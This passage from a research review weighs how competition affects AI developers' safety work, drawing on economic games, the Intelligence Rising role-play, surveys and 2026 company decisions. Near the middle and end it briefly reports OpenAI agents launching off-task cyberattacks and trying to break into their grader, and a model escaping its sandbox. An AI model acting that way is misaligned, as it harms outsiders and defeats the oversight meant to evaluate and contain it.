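### When nobody knows how much caution is enough

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested what happens when the target is uncertain. Groups of ten had to contribute enough tokens to avoid a loss of €15 per person. Some groups knew they needed 150 tokens, while others knew only that the target lay between 100 and 200. In further treatments, the size of the loss was uncertain.

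Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the loss, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a token costs its giver €1. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the others have given 149, the last token saves its giver €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more token lowers the risk by about 1 percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the giver and €1.50 to the group, so the group gains but the giver loses. Without a known threshold to coordinate on, the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

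*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that later experiments have found the same collapse in cooperation. People still cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none, but often not enough to avoid the loss.

Nobody knows how many safety tests AI developers could skip before causing a disaster, so the uncertain version is probably closer to their situation. If so, warnings that AI could be catastrophic may restrain developers less than an agreed limit they can recognise before they cross it. This inference comes from games about saving money, in which nobody could win a prize by contributing less than the others.

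### Do promises help?

Players could announce their planned contributions in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment but not in Milinski and colleagues'. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of such announcements directly in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*. They had 240 students play the savings game in groups of six, with a 50% risk of losing everything if the group missed its target.

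A computer made the contributions in the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it took €2 per round from everyone. In the other half, it took €4 from three players and nothing from the other three, so that some were richer than others when they began to choose for themselves. Half of the groups of each kind could also make non-binding pledges, once after round 3 and again after round 7. These are the numbers of groups that reached the target:

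| | Equal start | Unequal start |
|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pledges | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Across both kinds of start, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. That difference could still be due to chance (*p* is about 0.11), so the evidence is too weak to support Tavoni and colleagues' statement that communication increased success "dramatically". The students largely kept their word. For the last three rounds, groups with an unequal start pledged an average of €32.6 and gave €31.8, while those with an equal start pledged €29.6 and gave €30.0.

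Rich players also gave more at the start in groups that went on to succeed. In round 4, the first in which students could choose, they gave an average of €3.17, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by the rich is important, but they didn't assign anyone to be generous, so part of the difference may exist because some groups happened to contain more cooperative people. Leadership would also be a bigger sacrifice in a race, because a leading company that slows down may lose its lead, while a rich player who gives more in the savings game loses only some money.

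Another experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, compared groups of 3, 7 and 11 people with and without a very simple form of communication. Groups that could communicate did better and tended to keep investing even when well short of the target. Larger groups succeeded less often.

In all these games, a promise to contribute can be worth keeping, because a person who expects the others to contribute enough often does best by contributing too. In the AI race game, whether a promise is worth keeping depends on the ceiling. If both players promise to start with Safe and then copy each other, breaking the promise in round 1 loses money on average at the 90% ceiling but gains slightly at 60%. Talking might therefore reduce Unsafe play more at 90% than at 60%, which would finally produce the difference that Fernández Domingos and Han expected.

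A binding commitment could work at both ceilings. Each player might hand over a deposit before the race and lose it after a single Unsafe choice. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player can gain at most about 44 ECU on average by breaking the agreement at the 60% ceiling, and about 40 at the 90% ceiling. A deposit of 45 ECU, or 90 pence, should therefore be enough to deter players who care only about money. An experiment could show how many people would agree to pay it, and whether those who refused planned to choose Unsafe or didn't trust the procedure.

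### Punishing a rival without racing

A player in the AI race game who wants to punish a reckless rival has to become reckless too. In *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, Irwin reviews earlier research and concludes that cooperation improves when people can punish defectors without withdrawing their own cooperation. A separate punishment option in the race would also help researchers interpret players' choices. If players used it after a rival's Unsafe choice and otherwise stayed Safe, their usual response of choosing Unsafe would look more like retaliation than fear of losing.

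*Winners don't punish* (2008), by Dreber and colleagues, reports a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which, like the race game, two people played repeatedly without knowing which round would be the last. Some participants could only cooperate or defect, while others could also pay to reduce their partner's earnings. This option increased cooperation but not average earnings, because punishment was expensive for both players. The participants who earned the most tended not to punish.

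Punishment might be more attractive in a race, where holding back a rival helps a player win. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* explores this in theory by adding players who always choose Safe but respond to a rival's Unsafe choice by slowing down both the rival and themselves in the next round. If the punishment is strong enough to stop both players, safe behaviour spreads throughout the dilemma zone, where unsafe development would otherwise take over even though developers as a group would earn more by being safe. But at lower risks, where developers as a group earn more by being unsafe, punishment can hold back useful innovation. Rewarding safe players with extra speed avoids this problem.

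Only safe players can punish in this model, and they punish only unsafe behaviour. According to the paper, real competitors might interfere with each other for worse reasons, for instance by launching a cyberattack to get ahead. An experiment with people would have to allow for this, because if players could pay to set a rival back half a step, some would probably do this to a careful rival to win the prize.

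### Does talk of a race change people's minds?

All participants in the AI race game read the same description of a race, so the experiment can't show whether that description made them more reckless. Survey experiments can test the effect of wording by giving randomly chosen people different descriptions of the same situation. The closest example is *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI. It presented Americans with different arguments about an AI arms race between the United States and China, and concluded that communicating the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs.

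*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a much smaller test with 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum with many discussions of AI risk. About half of them first imagined being the US president and learning that China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI. They had to decide whether to order a military strike, and 38% said yes. Everyone then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries within the next 100 years:

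| | Without the scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust pause in AI development by both countries | 13% | 19% |
| Moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

The combined difference is barely significant (*p* = 0.040), and 42 answers from one online community are weak evidence about anyone else. The participants also estimated what governments would do, not what they would choose themselves, so someone could become more confident that countries will cooperate and still cut corners in a race.

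Ordinary opinion surveys are useful background, though they don't test how describing AI development as a race affects people's views. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries about regulations whose features varied at random, and found that they favoured safety over innovation on average. Respondents gave up nothing by stating these preferences, unlike players who chose Safe in the race game.

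### Intelligence Rising: a race with governments and companies

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the future of AI that includes nearly everything missing from the AI race game: several players, shared danger, negotiation, secret projects and attacks on rivals. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from running 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

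Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risks. The others were for existing groups, such as AI companies, think tanks and university courses, and usually had 8 to 12 participants. In at least ten games, more than half of the participants worked in AI development or governance.

Players normally form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, the teams negotiate, then commit to their decisions without knowing what the others have decided. Each team can take up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words. For example, the Chinese government might try to steal research from Alphabet, or the American government might offer visas to AI researchers. Each team also divides its research effort among projects, and it can keep either kind of decision secret.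 The facilitator decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power, and sometimes rolling dice.

A company that spends research effort on safety has less left for reaching the most advanced level of AI, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe. Often several teams reach this level in the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and a single unsafe system is enough for the story to end badly, even for teams that were careful. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be 64% with two teams and 41% with four.

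The facilitators noticed that companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their research effort into advancing AI. Companies turned to safety only near the end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew about the risks before they played.

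Players were more willing to stop earlier. In the preprint of the same paper, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) write that games often went better when players paused development before reaching the most advanced level. Cooperation between governments also helped. But few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology together, and teams often broke the agreements they made. After a treaty, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose not to.

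In quite a few games of *Intelligence Rising*, the team that was behind attacked the leader, often through a cyber operation, to stop it from deploying its AI. Trailing players don't have this option in the AI race game, where they can only speed up. A leader who expected an attack had another reason to hurry.

### How much can a role-play prove?

These observations can't show that competition caused the risk-taking, because the facilitators ran no comparison games with a single developer, a smaller reward for winning or a binding safety agreement. The absence of any delay in 43 games is unlikely to be a coincidence, but players might have gone ahead for many reasons, including that they feared their rivals, wanted a dramatic ending or thought a real company would do the same. A session also has to finish, so a team that waits in the last turn may never get to deploy its AI, whereas a real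 company can release a product a few months later.

Some of the patterns are built into the game, because its designers wrote the rules so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The facilitators' finding that companies usually outpaced governments therefore partly reflects the game's design. The three facilitators also decided how players' actions turned out, and all of them helped to create the game and write the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

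The records are also incomplete, because facilitators filled in a form about the main events for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, they relied on memory and on reports they had written for some of their clients, so the paper mostly uses words like "often" and "usually" instead of numbers. They also shared their experiences with each other over the years, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

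However, the role-play is a much better source of ideas about how a race could become dangerous. Fernández Domingos and Han recorded thousands of choices between two buttons, so they could never have observed a company lobbying for safety while neglecting it, or a government sabotaging a laboratory it couldn't catch up with. Players with experience in AI development or policy may also think of moves that an experimenter wouldn't.

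Researchers could test some of these ideas with simpler games. For example, to find out whether inspections prevent teams from breaking agreements, they could randomly assign groups to a treaty with reliable inspections or one with none, then count how many teams secretly continue their research. The existing sessions can't show this because the teams chose how much effort to put into verification, and those that worked hardest on it may already have intended to comply.

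## How far do the results carry over to real AI developers?

Nobody appears to have measured how much competition changes the safety work of a real AI developer. Any conclusion about companies therefore depends on how their situation differs from that of a player in the AI race game, and on indirect evidence from other fields and from what developers have said and done. These are the main differences. The last column is an inference about how each would affect a company, compared with the players:

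| | AI race game | AI developer | Likely effect on corner-cutting at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A prize of £2 | Billions of dollars | Unclear |
| Who decides | One person, within two minutes | Specialists, executives and a board | Depends on what the incentives reward |
| Precautions | Safe or Unsafe | Many kinds, some invisible to customers | Less where customers notice, more where they don't |
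| Odds of disaster | Stated in the instructions | Disputed among experts | Probably more |
| Warnings | None | Accidents and near misses during development | Less |
| Who suffers from a disaster | Only the player | Outsiders as well | More, if the company mainly considers its own losses |
| Reputation | Anonymous players, one race | Staff, customers and investors remember | Less |
| Law | No penalties | Liability and some regulation | Less |

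The size of the stakes matters less than how much a developer would lose from a disaster compared with losing the race. If every payment in the game were a billion times larger, a player who wanted to maximise average earnings would make the same choices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes AI companies as racing for market share that may decide whether they survive. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second has little more to lose from an accident than from losing the race. It is in much the same position as a player who is bound to finish behind and therefore can't suffer a setback.

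### Would professionals play differently?

In experiments, professionals often behave like students, the usual participants. In *Laboratory Experiments: Professionals versus Students* (2015), the economist Guillaume Fréchette reviewed 13 studies that allow a comparison and concluded that, overall, the results were mostly the same for both groups.

When professionals differ from students, they aren't always more rational. *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (Haigh and List, 2005) tested traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and students on the same kind of gamble that Eriksen and Kvaløy later used in their tournament. Both groups invested less when they saw their results more often, even though the odds were the same, and the traders reacted more strongly.

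Competition can also affect professionals more than students. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. A prize for the best performers led professionals who were behind to take more risk, and it influenced the students too. A ranking without a prize affected only the professionals. If AI executives care about their position in the same way, falling behind could affect their decisions more than it affected players in the race game, where the evidence for such an effect is weak.

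Finance may attract unusually competitive people, though, and the experiment resembled their daily work. No published race experiment appears to have tested AI company executives. The nearest substitute is the role-play *Intelligence Rising*. Many of its players worked in AI development or governance, and no team postponed its most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns.

Executives also rarely decide alone. Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, internal advisers recommend whether to release a system. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews experiments in which groups usually came closer than individuals to the predictions of game theory.

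In the race game, calculating players would choose Unsafe more often than the participants did when the risk ceiling was 60%, and less often when it was 90%. A company board that calculates in this way might therefore respond more strongly to the level of risk than the participants did, which wouldn't necessarily make the company safer.

### Many precautions and no agreed odds

A player has one precaution to take or skip in each round, whereas a developer has many. It can protect a model from theft, train it to behave as intended, test it for dangerous abilities, block misuse and monitor the model after release. Competition may affect each of these differently. Customers notice when a model deletes their files, so preventing this helps a company compete, but they are unlikely to notice that the company skipped a test of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. A company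 under pressure therefore has a reason to move staff from hidden precautions to visible ones. It might even spend more on safety in total while the risk of a catastrophe grew, which can't happen in a game with only one precaution.

Players could also see a figure for their risk throughout the race, which nobody can give a real developer. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of risk. The experts ranked competition between developers or states among the five most severe. On average, they saw a 16.6% chance that it would lead to a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

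The margin of error for this average runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, but that range reflects uncertainty about the panel's average, not how widely the experts' opinions vary. Saeri and colleagues also note that the figures summarise expert beliefs rather than measured frequencies. A developer who thinks the danger is much smaller can't be proved wrong in advance.

Disagreement of this kind can lead an industry to take risks that most of its members would reject. Suppose releasing a new kind of system carries a 30% risk of disaster, and each of five companies would release it if it thought the risk was below 20%. If their estimates are 10%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 50%, the company with the lowest estimate goes ahead, even though the average estimate is correct. Trout includes this problem, called the unilateralist's curse, in a survey of the industry's distorted incentives, along with the overconfidence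 of company founders. However, players in the race game responded little to the stated odds, so knowing them probably didn't hold anyone back much.

Real development also produces warnings while the race is still going on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, gives two reasons for slowing down: this incident and the fact that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

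A near miss can make developers more careful while they can still prevent a disaster. This one also shows that an AI system can attack outsiders before its developer has won anything, which cannot happen under the game's rules.

### Who pays for a disaster?

Unlike a setback in the game, a real accident can harm outsiders. Liability law is supposed to make the responsible company pay for that harm, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. If it considered only its finances, it would spend no more than that to remove the risk.

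Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance business, argues that markets and liability prevent small product accidents much better than catastrophes. Customers avoid a product that often harms them, so the seller loses money even if nobody sues. This pressure is weaker for a rare disaster that mainly affects people who never bought the product. The law therefore probably makes developers more careful about everyday failures than players in the experiments are, but it may do little about the dangers that dominate the debate over AI races.

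Regulation can fill part of this gap. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Voluntary caution can put a company behind its competitors, and players in the race game had no protection against this. A rule that applies to all competitors gives that protection, because they all have to obey it.

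Companies can also talk to each other and check each other's work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, and an agreement among members of an industry association to share safety information. But antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output or divide up markets, may discourage them from going further. An agreement to postpone new models could be seen as restricting output. Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies even when their plans are legal.

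### Races in science and competition between garages

Evidence from outside AI shows that people with careers and businesses at stake sometimes cut corners under competition. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. These scientists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. The first team to publish gets most of the credit, so a team that takes more time to refine its structure risks losing that credit.

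Hill and Stein estimated how promising each project looked before anyone had solved the protein's structure. The more promising projects attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster and with lower quality. Important proteins might be harder to study, which could also explain the lower quality, so Hill and Stein also looked at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. These scientists rushed promising projects less, and the quality of their work suffered less.

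This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of competition than anything in the AI race experiment, because the work was similar but the pressure to be first varied. The scientists weren't randomly assigned, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The damage is also milder than in an AI disaster, because another team can improve a poor structure later. But the scientists' choice resembles a developer's decision about how long to test. More time improves the work in ways that outsiders may not notice immediately, while a rival could publish at any moment.

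*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined rule-breaking among firms, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests by more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. The state limited what the facilities could charge, so they couldn't compete freely on price, but they could attract customers by being lenient. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle had failed, which helps to explain the leniency.

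The researchers couldn't assign competitors at random, and areas with many garages may differ from areas with few. Still, the study suggests why competition could have opposite effects on different kinds of AI safety. The car owners wanted their cars to pass, and the people who breathed the exhaust didn't choose the garage, so competition rewarded garages for satisfying their customers even when this harmed other people. An AI company's customers may want reliable software and strong privacy, and competition should then improve both. But if safeguards annoy them by sometimes blocking harmless requests, competition could weaken those safeguards.

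### What developers say about careless rivals

Two leading AI developers refer directly to competitors in their policies. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

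This clause resembles the Conditionally Safe strategy in the race game, although OpenAI says it would stay more careful than its rival rather than copy it. The clause also only describes what OpenAI might do, and doesn't show that it has ever lowered a requirement in response to a competitor.

Concern for public safety could also explain such a clause. If a rival's system already helps anyone who asks with a dangerous task, OpenAI's safeguards against the same task prevent less harm, and a company that cared only about public safety might move its efforts elsewhere. Such a company would relax only the safeguards that the rival's release had made less useful, whereas a company that mainly feared losing customers would relax whichever safeguards annoyed them most.

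Anthropic's policy changed more clearly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures did not keep up with its models' abilities. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the protections each level of capability would require. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. *The Voluntary Brake* describes the replacement as safety roadmaps, regular risk reports and commitments that depend more on what rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, in force since July 2026, includes an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

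According to Firstpost, Anthropic told *Business Insider* that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". These statements are the most direct evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment at a leading developer, because the company itself gave competition as a reason.

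However, a company's explanation of its own behaviour can be self-serving. Blaming rivals is more attractive than admitting that a promise had become inconvenient or was badly designed. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also wrote that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years, and that it wanted to be more transparent and accountable.

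Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that a careful developer who pauses alone may make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. Gan's model partly supports this, since one laboratory's restraint achieves far less in it than a common rule. But every developer can make the same argument, and if each believes it is more careful than the others, they can all conclude that they should keep going.

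### Did competition shorten safety tests?

The best-known evidence of a developer doing less safety work, rather than just changing a written promise, concerns the time OpenAI spends on testing. The Decoder mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the process, reported that some testers now had days for evaluations that used to take months, and linked the change to competitive pressure.

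Shorter testing isn't necessarily less thorough. In its update that month, OpenAI wrote that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. A company that goes from one release a year with 12 weeks of testing to four releases with three weeks each still tests for 12 weeks a year. If each release is also a smaller change from the previous one, three weeks may be enough. A computer can also run thousands of tests overnight that would have taken people weeks.

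Competition might still be the reason for releasing models more often. The automated tests could then be a sensible response to that pressure, or they could miss problems that only a patient human tester would find. The length of the testing period shows that OpenAI became faster, but not whether it became less careful. To find that out, an investigator would need a list of the tests that OpenAI planned and carried out for each model, and of the faults that appeared after release.

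### Developers that slowed down

In the second half of 2026, both companies also chose to slow down. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and its protection against theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment.

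Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would halve it. Anthropic's decision to delay contradicts the strongest version of the race argument, in which no competitor can slow down alone. The delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. A company can abandon a promise and still do much of what the promise was meant to achieve, so policy documents don't reliably show whether a company will do more or less than it has committed to.

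Competition may still have shortened the delay. Without rivals, Anthropic might have waited six months instead of six weeks. Delaying was also easier for Anthropic than for most companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written before the delay was announced, Karpf (2026) describes Anthropic as the current leader in the race, with two profitable quarters in a row and plans to sell shares to the public. Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself and whether Amodei, whose company was winning, should set the industry's pace.

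A company that leads the race may gain from slowing it, and one about to sell shares may want to look responsible. The company's existing models stayed on sale, so it lost no immediate income from them. Amodei says Anthropic's voluntary steps show that it believes in the laws he proposes. Any of these motives could have contributed, and so could a sincere fear of the next model.

According to Amodei, no safety or security incident caused the delay. But two months earlier he had written that every leading AI company should act as if the incident with OpenAI's agents had happened to it. The delay may therefore be a response to a warning from a competitor, and players in the race game never received such a warning.

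At OpenAI, the connection with an incident is more direct. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later said that a pause after a sandbox escape took place in September and came "at a real competitive cost". It isn't clear whether the two accounts describe the same pause.

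Competition can't explain why OpenAI paused training, but factors other than concern for safety could have made pausing easier. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, mentions resignations, public warnings from former researchers and a shortage of computing power so severe that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. During such a shortage, pausing training can free some computing power for paying customers.

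### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI called for limits that would apply to all leading developers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

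OpenAI says shared rules are necessary so that careful companies aren't left behind. This is an admission from inside the industry that caution is a competitive disadvantage, and it fits the claim that developers would take more care if they could rely on their rivals to do the same.

However, proposing a rule is much easier than following one. As Constantin points out, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply or what would happen to one that didn't. A company might support limits because it fears a disaster, wants to avoid stricter laws or wants to hold back a competitor that is ahead. The proposal's effect on OpenAI's behaviour would be better evidence, but the company had only just published it.

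Such an agreement also needs government help. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would require government support, which agrees with Felstead's warning about antitrust law. The lack of an agreement so far is therefore only weak evidence that developers don't want one.

### Can safety be good for business?

Competition could also reward caution. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence. He thinks there is also a real race to the bottom, and that this counteracts it.

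Choosing safety could plausibly help a company recruit, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and many of them worry about the technology. Players in the race game could not attract a better team by choosing Safe. But the evidence for this effect comes from the head of a company that benefits from the claim, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. If so, other companies may overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

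Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't. Neither gives a count to show which is more common.

Fear of a public disaster is another commercial reason for caution, but part of the benefit of that caution goes to competitors. Trout compares a major AI accident with the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which damaged the reputation of the whole nuclear industry. Suppose an accident at any of five equally large AI companies would cost each of them $2 billion in lost business. A company that prevents one saves the industry $10 billion but itself only $2 billion. It would refuse to pay $3 billion for the necessary precautions, although the five together would be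 better off if it paid. Concern for reputation therefore encourages some spending on safety but not enough, and an agreement to share the cost of safety research could help.

Companies also have the strongest incentives to be careful where outsiders can see what they do. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and by the end of November it had begun working with them. If other developers did the same, evaluators could study AI the way Hill and Stein studied biology, by recording for each new model which tests the company planned, which it completed and when its rivals released competing models.

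Unexpected releases by competitors would be more informative about the effect of competition than a simple comparison of busy and quiet periods. That comparison would be misleading, because companies choose their own release dates and may hurry for reasons unrelated to rivals. If developers dropped planned tests more often in the weeks after a rival's surprise release than in the weeks before, competition would be the most likely reason. The evaluators could then check whether the same companies became more careful when a rival publicly slowed down.
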